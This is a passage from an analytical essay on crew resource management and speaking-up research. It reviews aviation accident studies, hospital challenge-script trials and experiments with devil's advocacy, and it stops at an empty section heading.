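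Much of what crew resource management teaches is routine. Before a flight, the captain briefs the crew on the plan and asks them to speak up if they see anything wrong. During the flight, the pilot who is not flying cross-checks the instruments, calls out deviations and works through checklists aloud with the other pilot. The first officer must also monitor the captain's decisions, whoever is flying.

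The part of crew resource management that deals most directly with speaking up is called inquiry, advocacy and assertion. A first officer who thinks an approach is too fast might ask whether the captain means to slow down, recommend abandoning the landing, then hold to that recommendation until the captain addresses it. The FAA describes advocacy as arguing for the best course "even though it may involve conflict with others". Some airlines also adopted fixed scripts for escalating a concern, such as the two-challenge rule.

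Simulator sessions are usually "no-jeopardy", meaning that the instructor gives no pass or fail grade. They can be poor practice in challenging, because the pilot at the controls may fly well and leave the other pilot nothing to object to. The NTSB therefore suggested that the flying pilot make a procedural or decision error on purpose, for training instead of testing. The board acknowledged that this would make the exercise less realistic and might teach bad habits, but judged that the practice outweighed these drawbacks. It reported no trial of the idea.

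Captains need training too. The NTSB cited a paper from the 1979 workshop, which argued that a captain's personality and style strongly influence whether a first officer asks questions or asserts anything. The NTSB recommended that captains practise both giving and receiving challenges, during their first flights as captain and at annual checks.

Timing was another problem. In the accidents the NTSB studied, 53% of first officers were in their first year in that position at the airline, so an annual refresher might have come too late for them. A pilots' union survey in 1993 produced usable answers about eight large airlines, and three of those gave newly promoted first officers no full-flight simulator practice of this kind. CRM was still voluntary for many carriers. The NTSB asked the FAA to make it compulsory, which the FAA later did. (John Lauber, who co-edited the proceedings of the NASA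 workshop, was by then one of the board's five members.)

### Errors that nobody challenged

Large US airlines had 293 accidents between 1978 and 1990. The NTSB carried out major investigations of 75, and in 37 of those it named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Its staff later reviewed the records of the 37 and counted 302 errors. Of these, 232 were primary errors, such as skipping a checklist, and 70 were failures by another crew member to monitor or challenge a primary error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures. In 53 of the 70, the unchallenged error was one the board had already named as a cause of the accident.

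The NTSB's counts also show which kinds of error went unchallenged most often:

| Type of primary error | Example | Number | Recorded as unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Not calling for the taxi checklist | 73 | 11 (15%) |
| Aircraft handling | Pulling the nose up too fast on take-off | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Tactical decision | Not abandoning an unstable approach | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| Situational awareness | Descending too early | 19 | 13 (68%) |
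| Four other types | Misreading a fuel gauge | 43 | 9 (21%) |

The percentages are probably too low, because investigators could not always tell whether anyone had objected, and where one failure to challenge covered several similar errors, they linked it to only one. But the gap between procedural and decision errors is large, and the board explains it plausibly. A missed checklist item is plainly wrong, and pointing it out offends nobody. To challenge a decision, a first officer has to conclude that the captain's judgement is faulty and then choose when to say so, knowing that the captain may take it as an attack on their authority. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were failures to act. No single event marks the point when a captain should have turned back, so it is easy to keep waiting.

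The study cannot show how much of this was reluctance to speak, because the NTSB could not determine whether the second crew member missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), its letter reporting the findings to the FAA, explains that a mistake of perception or attention "rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage". The category therefore combines failures at the first two steps in stopping an error, noticing it and objecting to it. Tiredness may have contributed to both. The NTSB counted 3.2 monitoring failures per accident in six crews who had been awake for over 13 hours on average, and 2.3 in six crews who had been awake for about five hours, but with so few crews the difference could easily be chance.

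The study also did not compare the accidents with flights that landed safely. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, but the board declined to draw any conclusion from that. It had no figure for how often first officers challenge captains' errors on ordinary flights. Silence would be less dangerous than the study suggests if first officers let a great many errors pass on those flights, and more dangerous if they catch nearly all of them. The study did not count needless challenges either, so its data give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

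### What the cockpit recordings show

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied 172 transcripts of crew conversations from accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. Research assistants read 14,128 conversational turns (everything one person says before somebody else speaks) by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked each turn that raised a hazard or a concern. Somebody raised one in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was Air India 182, which was destroyed by a bomb. On average, 14% of the turns in a transcript raised a concern.

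This finding is compatible with the NTSB's because the two studies count different things. The NTSB counted each error that nobody caught. Noort and colleagues count a crew as having spoken up if anyone, including the captain, mentioned a hazard at any point in the transcript. The crew of United 173 meets that definition. The paper quotes the first officer saying "We can't make anything" as the engines were failing, after which the captain had the first officer declare an emergency. It codes this as a concern that led to immediate action, which is accurate, but so is the NTSB's record that the first officer had not raised the issue of fuel in time.

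Other remarks in the transcripts were early enough but vague. Before Trans World Airlines 514 flew into a mountain in 1974, the first officer said "I hate the altitude jumping around", and the captain did not pursue it. So total silence in the cockpit is rare before a crash, and a course that only got people to say something would not address the usual problem, because crews may still speak too late or too indirectly to change what the captain does.

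Noort and colleagues also coded how other crew members responded within the next three turns. They scored disagreement −1, no response 0, verbal agreement 1 and immediate action 2. The average over 1,090 responses was 0.89, which is close to verbal agreement. In 82 accidents every response was favourable, and in 33 the crew responded poorly more than once. Most of the responses they counted were favourable, although they write in their discussion that crews often ignored or rejected concerns. Some crews crashed even though they had raised concerns and listened to them. The first officer of Scandinavian Airlines 751 raised the engine trouble several times and the crew took it seriously, but ice from the wings had already damaged the engines.

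Recordings with poorer responses contained less speaking up, which is consistent with brush-offs discouraging people from trying again. But the relationship is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between recordings. The analysis also compares whole recordings, so it cannot show that the poor responses came first.

*Power distance* is the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as normal. Noort and colleagues could not determine each pilot's nationality, so they used a published index for the country where the airline was registered. A 50-point rise on that index, about half the scale, made junior crew roughly 1.5 times less likely to raise a concern in any given turn, while captains raised more concerns. Power distance had no clear relationship with how people responded to junior crew, so juniors in more hierarchical settings seem to have held back even though their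 captains were not measurably worse listeners.

The results on CRM are harder to interpret. Noort and colleagues expected crews to speak up more after about 1981, when the training began, but found that they spoke up less. Responses to concerns became more favourable. Both changes were concentrated in countries with low power distance, which fits the idea that CRM suits some cultures better than others. However, the test result printed for the change in responses, F(1, 133) = 1.685, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, which would not normally count as evidence of a change, while the p-value printed beside it is below 0.001. The degrees of freedom are most likely misprinted. The comparison showing that crews listened to juniors less than to captains has the same mismatch. Both findings are tentative until somebody reanalyses the public data.

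Noort and colleagues suggest that crews spoke up less because captains listened better, so nobody had to repeat a concern, or because CRM prevented some accidents. Longer recordings could also explain the decline. Older cockpit recorders kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s keep two hours. If the newer transcripts include more ordinary conversation, concerns will make up a smaller share of what is said even if crews raise just as many. The year 1981 also marks the start of CRM only roughly, because smaller airlines and other countries adopted it later.

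The coding deserves some caution because the researchers checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts and found it moderate to good (0.62, where 1 is perfect).

### How people answer a concern

Noort and colleagues scored a listener's disagreement below silence, which assumes that the person who speaks up is right. Pandolfo and colleagues dropped that assumption. They studied 45 incidents, split equally among fatal crashes, accidents with damage but no deaths, and near misses with neither. They sorted the responses to concerns, which they call *safety listening*, by whether the listener engaged with what the speaker had said. On this view, a captain who considers a concern and rejects it for a good reason has listened well.

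| Response | Engages with the concern? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Yes | A crew stops its take-off when the controller says it is on the wrong runway |
| Declining | Yes | After a bird strike, the captain of US Airways 1549 turns down the offer of a runway the aircraft cannot reach |
| Questioning | Yes | A controller asks a lost crew which taxiways it has passed |
| Elaborating | Yes | A crew discusses a burning smell until it works out that the cargo is smoking |
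| Dismissing | No | An engineer warns about falling airspeed and the captain asks where the runway light is |
| Token listening | No | A crew confirms an order to descend to 3,500 feet and collides with another aircraft at 4,000 |

Engaging does not by itself make a flight safe. Pandolfo and colleagues class the KLM captain's "What do you say?" before the collision at Tenerife as questioning, which counts as engaging. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway full of aircraft and told the controller that they could see lights on the runway. The controller correctly replied that the runway was clear, which answered the question about clearance but did not explain the lights. The crew of another aircraft then said over the open channel that Air Canada was above the taxiway, and the controller ordered the Air Canada flight to climb away.

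In dense fog in 1999, a controller refused to believe that United 1448 was on an active runway and told its crew to stop talking. Here too, a third party took up the concern when a US Airways crew, cleared to take off, would not move until somebody had established where the United aircraft was. These cases suggest that a concern has a better chance if a second person can take it up, and that a course should teach people to back each other as well as to speak for themselves.

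Sometimes a crew should refuse a human instruction. In 2001 a controller meant to tell one Japan Air Lines flight to descend but gave the instruction to another, Flight 907, whose collision-warning system was signaling its crew to climb. The crew obeyed the controller, and the two aircraft narrowly missed each other. A crew trained only to act on every human warning would have made the same mistake, because the correct instruction came from the machine.

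Trained coders applied the categories fairly consistently in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), with agreement scores between 0.73 and 0.87 on transcripts they had not seen before. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, then used the tool on 412 incidents and found that good listening helped crews recover an accurate shared picture of the situation, which was associated with less severe outcomes.

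That link between listening and outcome may partly reflect how the replies were coded. Pandolfo and colleagues report that dismissal and token listening were hard to recognise from a single reply and became apparent from later events and accident reports. A coder who knows that the aircraft hit a mountain is more likely to read "climbing immediately" as an empty promise. Transcripts also cannot show why someone failed to respond. One private pilot seemed to ignore repeated warnings about restricted airspace but was on a different radio frequency and never heard them. The NTSB had the same difficulty working out why some first officers said nothing.

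### Why crashes are a misleading sample

Nearly all of this evidence comes from flights that went wrong, so it leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up, the captain listened and everyone landed safely. Airlines protect recordings of normal flights, and cockpit recorders overwrite old audio. Pandolfo and colleagues therefore studied near misses using air traffic control radio, which does not pick up what the pilots say to each other.

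A sample like this can make a good practice look useless. Suppose captains make a serious error on 10,000 flights. These figures are invented.

| | Flights with a challenge that crash | Flights without one that crash | Total crashes | Share of crashes with a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 140 | 64% |
| Training makes challenges more common | 95 of 9,500 (1%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 120 | 79% |
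| Training makes captains listen better | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 95 | 47% |

In the first row, a challenge cuts the risk of a crash by four-fifths, yet somebody challenged the captain in most of the crashes. A researcher who saw only the 140 crashes might conclude that challenges do little good. In the last row, crews challenge exactly as often as before and the training works best, but challenges become rarer among the crashes because more of them succeed. This resembles the odd result after 1981. Noort and colleagues measured the share of remarks that raised a concern, not the share of crashes with a challenge, but the same selection can affect both. More successful challenges could therefore explain the decline they found, but so could other changes, so the decline is not evidence that CRM either failed or worked.

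The recordings show that speaking up often fails to prevent an accident, and that in some of those cases the listener had the information and did not use it. That is a good reason to train listeners, but the recordings do not show how often a better listener would have prevented the accident.

### Whether the training works

*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of CRM training. Participants liked the training, and it had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The 16 were a small fraction of existing evaluations, because most had not reported enough figures to calculate an effect.

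*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training in acute care domains* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) combined 20 studies of hospital teams. It reports effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is different from the d′ used to measure discrimination. Participants rated the courses 4.25 out of 5. The effect on knowledge was 1.05, on attitudes 0.22 and on behaviour 1.25. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.25 puts the average trained person ahead of about 89% of untrained people, and a d of 0.22 ahead of about 59%. There was too little evidence to establish any effect on patients or lasting effect.

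A behaviour effect of that size is impressive, and it is the best evidence that CRM changes what people do, but it is far from showing that CRM reduces accidents. These studies usually measure behaviour by having an observer rate teamwork, often in a simulator and soon after the course, when people know what the observer hopes to see. The rating also combines challenging with briefings, communication and task sharing, so a team could improve a great deal without anyone becoming more willing to contradict the person in charge. Even a higher score for assertiveness does not show whether people object to the right things.

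Defenders of CRM reply that accidents are too rare for a trial, and the arithmetic supports them. The NTSB cited crew errors in 29 fatal accidents at large US airlines over the 13 years from 1978 to 1990, or about 2.2 a year. Imagine that someone had randomly given CRM to half of all flights and that it halved the rate of such accidents. A third of them would then have happened in the trained half, where chance alone would put half. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the number of fatal accidents needed is:

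n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)]² / (1/2 − 1/3)² ≈ 68

With about 1.7 accidents a year across the two halves, the trial would have taken roughly 40 years. It would take longer at today's lower accident rates, or if the training cut the risk by less than half.

Defenders of CRM can also point to the death rate on US airlines, which fell from 0.42 per million passenger boardings in 1970–78 to 0.30 in 1979–85 and 0.18 in 1986–88. CRM was spreading during part of that time, but aircraft, simulators and air traffic control were also changing, and the first drop began before most crews had taken a course. The rarity of accidents reasonably explains the missing trials, but whether CRM has a benefit remains an open question. Airlines have accepted it because the reasoning is plausible, trained crews behave better in simulators, and a course costs little compared with a crash.

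The reply is weaker for hospitals, because surgical complications and drug errors are far more common than plane crashes and a large trial could measure them. That makes the lack of good evidence about patients harder to excuse.

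## Scripts for challenging a superior, tested in hospitals

Hospitals adopted crew resource management from aviation, and with it the *challenge script*, a fixed sequence of words and steps for raising and escalating a concern. Medical experiments provide better evidence on these scripts than accident records could, because an actor playing a doctor can make the same mistake in front of each of fifty trainees while researchers count how many object. Some of these experiments found that training made people challenge more, and others found no effect.

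### Three scripts and one patient

*Communication PACE*, a page on RCEMLearning, the teaching website of Britain's Royal College of Emergency Medicine, gives the best worked example. A doctor is examining a patient's stomach with a camera on a flexible tube while a nurse watches the monitor. The patient's oxygen saturation, normally about 95% or more, has fallen to 85%. The nurse asks about it, and the doctor says there is no problem.

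PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge, emergency. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) teaches two other scripts, the two-challenge rule and CUS (concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue). For the same patient, the three would run roughly as follows:

| Step | Two-challenge rule | CUS | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the concern: "Her oxygen is at 85%. Should we stop?" | "I'm concerned about her oxygen." | Probe: ask whether the doctor is happy with 85% |
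| 2 | Raise it again, more firmly | "I'm uncomfortable carrying on while it falls." | Alert: point out that the level is falling and too low |
| 3 | Call a supervisor and tell the team | "This is a safety issue. She isn't getting enough oxygen." | Challenge: tell the doctor to stop, because the level is now 80% |
| 4 | Go further up the chain of command if necessary | Notify a supervisor | Emergency: take the tube out and help the patient breathe |

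All three matter most just after a superior dismisses a concern. A nurse without a script who hears "no problems" has to decide whether to accept the answer, and accepting it is easier. With a script, the nurse has already decided to take the next step if the answer is unsatisfactory. The KLM flight engineer at Tenerife had no such rule and dropped the matter once the captain had answered.

Under AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a person whose concern is not adequately addressed must voice it at least twice, then take stronger action. AHRQ advises reserving the rule for situations with a high risk of harm, which should limit needless challenges. The rule also requires the listener to acknowledge the concern.

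CUS depends even more on the listener. According to AHRQ's *Tool: CUS*, its key words should catch attention as "danger" or "caution" does on a sign, which works only if the whole team has learned them. But versions differ. LITFL's *Speaking Up*, a page on a medical education site, teaches CUSS, which stands for concern, unsure, safety and stop. The last step of PACE varies too. In RCEMLearning's example, the nurse takes over from the doctor. Le Hegarat and Darvill's *Can you PACE yourself?* gives a version for suspected sepsis in which the speaker tells a colleague to escalate the patient's care "or I will".

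LITFL explains that starting gently and escalating in steps gives the senior person a chance to correct a mistake or clear up a misunderstanding without losing face. Colleagues of similar rank can also use these steps. In a role-play from the Minnesota Hospital Association, a surgeon worries about a patient's falling blood pressure, and the anaesthesiologist twice insists that it is fine. The surgeon works through CUS and ends by asking for a second anaesthesiologist.

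### Scoring a challenge

Many of the trials score challenges by how closely they follow *advocacy-inquiry*, a technique in which the speaker states an observation, then asks an open question about the other person's reasoning. *How to disagree better* recommends it to specialists who review antibiotic prescriptions, often from the chart without seeing the patient. The prescribing doctor may know something that isn't in the chart, and the question lets them say so. Because the answer may show that the objection was mistaken, advocacy-inquiry is the part of this training most likely to help people tell right decisions from wrong ones.

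Researchers have used several versions of the rating scale. One has six levels, illustrated here with the same patient:

| Score | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | |
| 2 | Hints | "Saturation 85%." |
| 3 | Asks about the plan or suggests an alternative | "Do you want to give her some oxygen?" |
| 4 | Presses the point repeatedly and starts a discussion | "It's still dropping. Shouldn't we take the tube out?" |
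| 5 | States the problem plainly and asks for the reasoning | "She's at 80% and the tube is still in. Why are we continuing?" |
| 6 | Steps in or calls for help | Takes the tube out |

The scale measures how direct a challenge is, so a blunt objection to a correct decision would score higher (5) than a mild question that exposed a fatal error (3). This problem seldom shows in the trials because the researchers build the scenario around a senior who is wrong. They can therefore calculate how often people challenge a wrong decision but not how often they challenge a correct one, and a course that taught people to contest everything would look excellent.

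### Trials that found an effect

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, gave 40 anaesthesia trainees opportunities to challenge a colleague in a simulator, before and after a debriefing that taught the rule and advocacy-inquiry. After the debriefing, the trainees challenged physicians more often and more effectively, but they did not improve at challenging nurses. They might have improved without the teaching, because by the second attempt they had already been through one case and knew what the exercise was about. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, add that the researchers had told the trainees to expect chances to speak up, and had hoped for much higher scores.

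A comparison with another course is more convincing because both groups get attention and practice. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) compared anaesthesia residents who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor with residents who had taken general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. Similarly, in a randomised trial by Weiss and colleagues, anaesthesia nurses and residents who practised assertiveness as a team were more likely to speak up than those who had only learned about effective teamwork.

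These two trials suggest that general teamwork training is not enough, and that employers who want people to challenge their superiors should have them practice doing so.

### Trials that found none

Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) reported the best-known negative result in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*. Between 2008 and 2011, practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions attended a compulsory course on managing crises. All took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up, 35 before a simulated operation and 36 after it, so the second group served as untrained controls. During the operation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the three events.

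With so few participants, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthesiologist. If that was the rate without training, the workshop would have had to raise it to about 56% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would have missed a rise to 40% nearly three times in four. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from 50 minutes of teaching, but weak evidence against a modest one.

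Raemer and colleagues also asked participants what had held them back and what had helped. The five hurdles they mentioned most often were:

- uncertainty about the issue
- stereotypes of other people on the team
- familiarity with the person
- respect for the person's experience
- the repercussions they expected

Five things helped people speak up: recognising that the situation called for it, having a script, being certain about the consequences, knowing the person, and getting a second opinion or help. Knowing the person could also hinder them, presumably because friends are easier to approach but people are more reluctant to embarrass them. A script supplies the words but does little to resolve uncertainty about whether anything is wrong.

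Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tried to change how students saw themselves. A week before a simulation, some of the 59 students wrote about how obedience could harm a patient and how they would prevent it, while others wrote about a neutral subject such as a holiday. In the simulation, an actor playing a senior doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube as the patient's oxygen fell. The actor dismissed suggestions and told the student, "It’s ultimately my responsibility for what happens here". Overall, 38 students (64%) challenged the doctor directly, and the writing exercise made no difference.

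In 2022, two colleges in Alberta ran a randomised trial with respiratory therapy students. All learned CUS in class, and half also played an online simulation in which they had to use CUS to persuade a doctor to treat a severe asthma attack properly. About two weeks later they faced much the same breathing-tube scenario, and success now meant making three clear, direct challenges. Of the 50 students whose results counted, 37 (74%) succeeded: 18 of the 23 who had played the simulation and 19 of the 27 who had not. The simulation group did 8 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from about 16 points worse to 32 points better, which is compatible with either a useful gain or some harm. Scoring also took some judgement, as the three raters watching the videos initially agreed on only 33 of the 50 students.

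The online practice may have taught students the CUS phrases without helping them succeed. Among students whose videos survived, 17 of 22 in the online group used at least one of the phrases, compared with 13 of 26 in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Students who succeeded used the phrases more often than those who failed, but anyone who makes three challenges has more chances to use them. Only two students used all three parts of the script.

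### The college that practised throughout

Success rates differed far more between the two colleges than between the two groups. At the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology, 19 of 20 students succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology. When the researchers asked why, staff at the southern college pointed to an instructor who had made students practise challenging authority from the start of the programme. Nobody at the northern college had a similar role.

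Years of practice with a mentor could plausibly explain the gap, which is too large to attribute easily to chance. But nobody randomly assigned students to colleges, and the researchers looked for a cause only after seeing the result. The students, the other teachers and the actors also differed. The actors who worked with the southern students do not seem to have made it easier for them, since two were rated slightly more intimidating than one of the northern actors. A trial that randomly assigned mentors to classes could settle the question, though it would need many classes.

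Six months later, 34 students returned for a different scenario. Of the 25 who had succeeded the first time, 9 now failed, while 3 of the 9 who had failed now succeeded. The researchers reported a significant decline (p = 0.04), but an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.15. The drop could be due to chance, and the result might have been different if all the students had returned.

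The second scenario was also hard because the errors were easy to miss. While the student checked a ventilator, a polite doctor inserted a line into the patient's artery and broke sterility three times, by wearing the wrong gloves, putting the line on a pad that was not sterile, and retrieving it from a rubbish bin and using it. Only 5 of the 34 students identified the gloves as a problem, and only 15 identified the bin. Some looked straight at the doctor during a breach and could not remember it afterwards, although almost all of them could explain the danger once somebody described it. The students had the knowledge and the script, but they often did not notice the error, which is the first of the three steps in stopping one.

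### Why the results disagree

Experience might explain why trainees improved in three of these studies and practising anaesthesiologists did not, but a fair test would give both groups the same course, and none of these trials did. Specialists have had years to form habits, and Raemer and colleagues concluded that speaking-up behaviour is "deeply rooted". But the Alberta students were less experienced than any resident, and neither the writing exercise nor the online simulation helped them. At the southern college, nearly everyone succeeded without the extra practice, so there was almost no room for improvement.

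The amount of practice probably matters too. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023) combined 11 studies in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors* and found that training significantly improved nurses' speaking-up behaviour. Adequate time, structured content and several teaching methods were critical to the improvement. O'Donovan and McAuliffe likewise recommend longer programmes with several components. Yet a debriefing between two simulated cases was enough to change what Pian-Smith's trainees did that same day. Short training may change behaviour briefly, and longer practice may make the change last. But of these experiments, only the Alberta trial brought people back months later, and it used a different scenario for the follow-up.

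The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Chen and colleagues found that nurses' behaviour improved but their attitudes and confidence did not, much as hospital CRM courses had a large effect on behaviour and a small one on attitudes. A study that relied on a confidence questionnaire could therefore miss a real change in behaviour. A questionnaire can also show improvement when behaviour has not changed. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections Among Operating Room Team Members* describes a Swiss trial of hygiene training in which 54 people practised in a simulator and 31 watched a video. The simulator group liked their training better and said they were more willing to speak up, but neither group felt significantly safer doing so. These results came from questionnaires, so they don't show whether either group spoke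 up more often.

Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, reviewed 34 studies and found most of them inconclusive. The great majority measured perceptions, or behaviour in a simulator or classroom, rather than what staff did with real patients. In some, the test hardly matched the training. One course taught new doctors to speak up to senior ones, but researchers assessed their behaviour by having them break bad news to patients and relatives. The course did not change how they behaved in that test, which is little evidence of whether they would challenge a consultant.

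Even counts from real hospitals are hard to interpret. Among the 14 programmes in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, one reported success because near misses and serious events that needed investigation fell, and another because staff reported more concerns about unprofessional behaviour. Both programmes may have worked, but recorded near misses also fall when people stop reporting them, and complaints also rise when behaviour gets worse.

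The trials indicate that rehearsing specific challenges can make trainees more direct in a simulator soon afterwards. There is little evidence that the improvement lasts or affects patient care, and the trials provide no evidence on whether people become better at choosing when to object. Health services still recommend the scripts. Healthcare Improvement Scotland, for example, lists CUS and PACE among its suggestions for safer care. Recommending them is defensible because they are inexpensive to teach, as long as health services don't assume that teaching them solves the problem.

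### The case for hints

Some researchers doubt that bluntness is the right goal. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) point out that pilots can argue out of their passengers' hearing, whereas labour ward staff work in front of a conscious patient and often her partner. They ran 13 simulated births in which an obstetrician had secretly agreed to make five errors, including asking for a drug that is dangerous for people with asthma and walking out during an emergency. The nurses, midwives, residents and family doctors rarely objected openly, and when they did respond, they mostly hinted.

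Some people hinted by saying that they felt uncomfortable, or by disguising an objection as a request to learn. Others stated a fact, such as how long the baby's heart rate had been low, and left the obstetrician to draw the conclusion. One obstetrician recalled arriving to find that the nurse had already prepared the pack for a caesarean. In interviews, leaders and staff said they preferred hinting to open disagreement, which they feared would damage the patient's trust.

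Taylor and colleagues do not claim that hints work better, and their simulations give a reason to doubt it. The obstetricians recognised many of the hints as challenges only during the debriefing. One of them said afterwards that "nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing". Participants also warned that a tired or distracted leader might miss a hint, and such leaders are the most likely to need one. Staff may prefer hints partly because hints are more comfortable for them, though not for the patient.

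The Alberta experiments don't settle the question either, though they seem to favor directness. In the 2021 study, students who never directly challenged the doctor read out the oxygen level about five times on average, compared with three times for those who did. These hints had no effect because the actor playing the doctor had been told to ignore them, whereas a real doctor might have responded to the second reading.

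People sometimes speak up more when an onlooker is present. In the same study, half the students worked beside an actor playing the patient's distressed sister, who questioned both them and the doctor. Among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when the sister was there, compared with 6 of 20 when she was not. The researchers had expected the distraction to make students more obedient. The sister's alarm may have made the danger harder to ignore, or given the students an ally. Because they were treating a mannequin, the students did not have to worry that a challenge would frighten the patient.

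The dispute is smaller than it appears because the graded scripts also begin with a hint. The probe in PACE would score about 3 on the six-level scale. But the scripts require the speaker to go further if the hint fails. A nurse can start with a quiet question in front of an awake patient, then speak more plainly or fetch another doctor if the answer is unsatisfactory. The students who kept reading out numbers were repeating the first step of a script without moving on to the next.

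### Training the person who hears the challenge

Hospitals can also train leaders who miss hints to notice them. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022) used the same simulated births to study the obstetricians. Many had thought they were approachable because they were never rude. After watching teams go along with obvious errors, some concluded that politeness was not enough. Pack and colleagues recommend that leaders spend time with the team, think aloud so others hear their doubts, and discuss their own mistakes afterwards. If a leader says "I think this is the right drug, but check me", a team member who objects is partly answering a request.

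Evidence from ordinary workplaces also suggests that leaders can undo their staff's training. Jones and colleagues describe a project that set up staff forums at 25 sites. It failed at seven, and at each of those a key leader, usually the physician or practice manager, kept control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. In other hospitals, executives toured the wards to ask about safety problems. Where they promised to address concerns but didn't, staff became less willing to take part in later programmes. In a more successful programme, nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected and supported challenges, then discussed obstacles and made their own plans. The nurses' speaking-up scores rose significantly and a comparison group's did not, although much of the evidence came from a survey.

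An approachable leader makes it easier to object, but that is not enough, because the trainee still has to recognise that the order is wrong and say so. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered anaesthesia trainees to give blood to a simulated patient who had refused transfusion under any circumstances for religious reasons. Most complied. Even in teams that the researchers had made less hierarchical, most trainees did not question the order.

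## Devil's advocates and red teams

Challenge scripts depend on someone present noticing a mistake and being willing to point it out. An organisation can instead assign someone to object. For centuries, the Catholic Church had an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, who argued against each proposed saint. Modern versions differ in what the critic produces and whether the critic believes it.

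| Arrangement | What the critic does | Does the critic believe the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Argues against a plan on instruction, without offering another | Not necessarily |
| Dialectical inquiry | Builds a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions, for the group to debate beside the first | Not necessarily |
| Authentic dissent | Objects because the plan seems wrong | Yes |
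| Red-team cell | Tests the assumptions behind an organisation's plans, as a separate team | It should report what it finds |

Suppose a company wants to build a factory abroad. A devil's advocate might argue that the sales forecast is too high. In dialectical inquiry, a second team would assume that sales will fall and work out a full alternative, such as licensing the product to a local firm. An authentic dissenter might make either argument, but would believe it. A red-team cell would find out where the forecast came from and how competitors are likely to respond.

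"Red team" has two other meanings. The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British body that examines security testers, defines red teaming as imitating an attack to test an organisation's defences, and complains that the lack of standard definitions confuses clients. AI companies use the term for attacking a model to find its faults, for example by writing prompts meant to draw out dangerous instructions. Both test a technical system, whereas a red-team cell tests people's reasoning. A company could therefore test its AI model thoroughly and still have nobody who questions the decision to rely on it.

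### Experiments with appointed critics

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison of devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in 1986. Groups of business students analysed a company's problems using one of the three methods. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members wrote a plan and the rest attacked it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, some members wrote a plan and the rest wrote a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed. Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to go on working together.

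In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their average member working alone. This is a fairly weak test, since the best member might still have done better than the group.

Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, Valacich and Schwenk describe the alternative to devil's advocacy in much of this work as an expert-based approach without conflict. An overseer who receives a confident recommendation from an AI system and hears nothing against it is in a similar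 position.

Researchers disagree about which of the two methods is better, and their results give employers no firm reason to prefer either. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in a 1986 study, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite in 25 groups (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*), although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to finish their plans. When students and experienced managers played a business game in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry worked better than devil's advocacy or consensus and left people more satisfied.

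Like the hospital trials, these experiments provide little evidence about needless objections. In most planning exercises, judges rate the quality of plans that are not simply right or wrong, so the results cannot show whether critics also talk groups out of good plans.

### Whether the critic has to mean it

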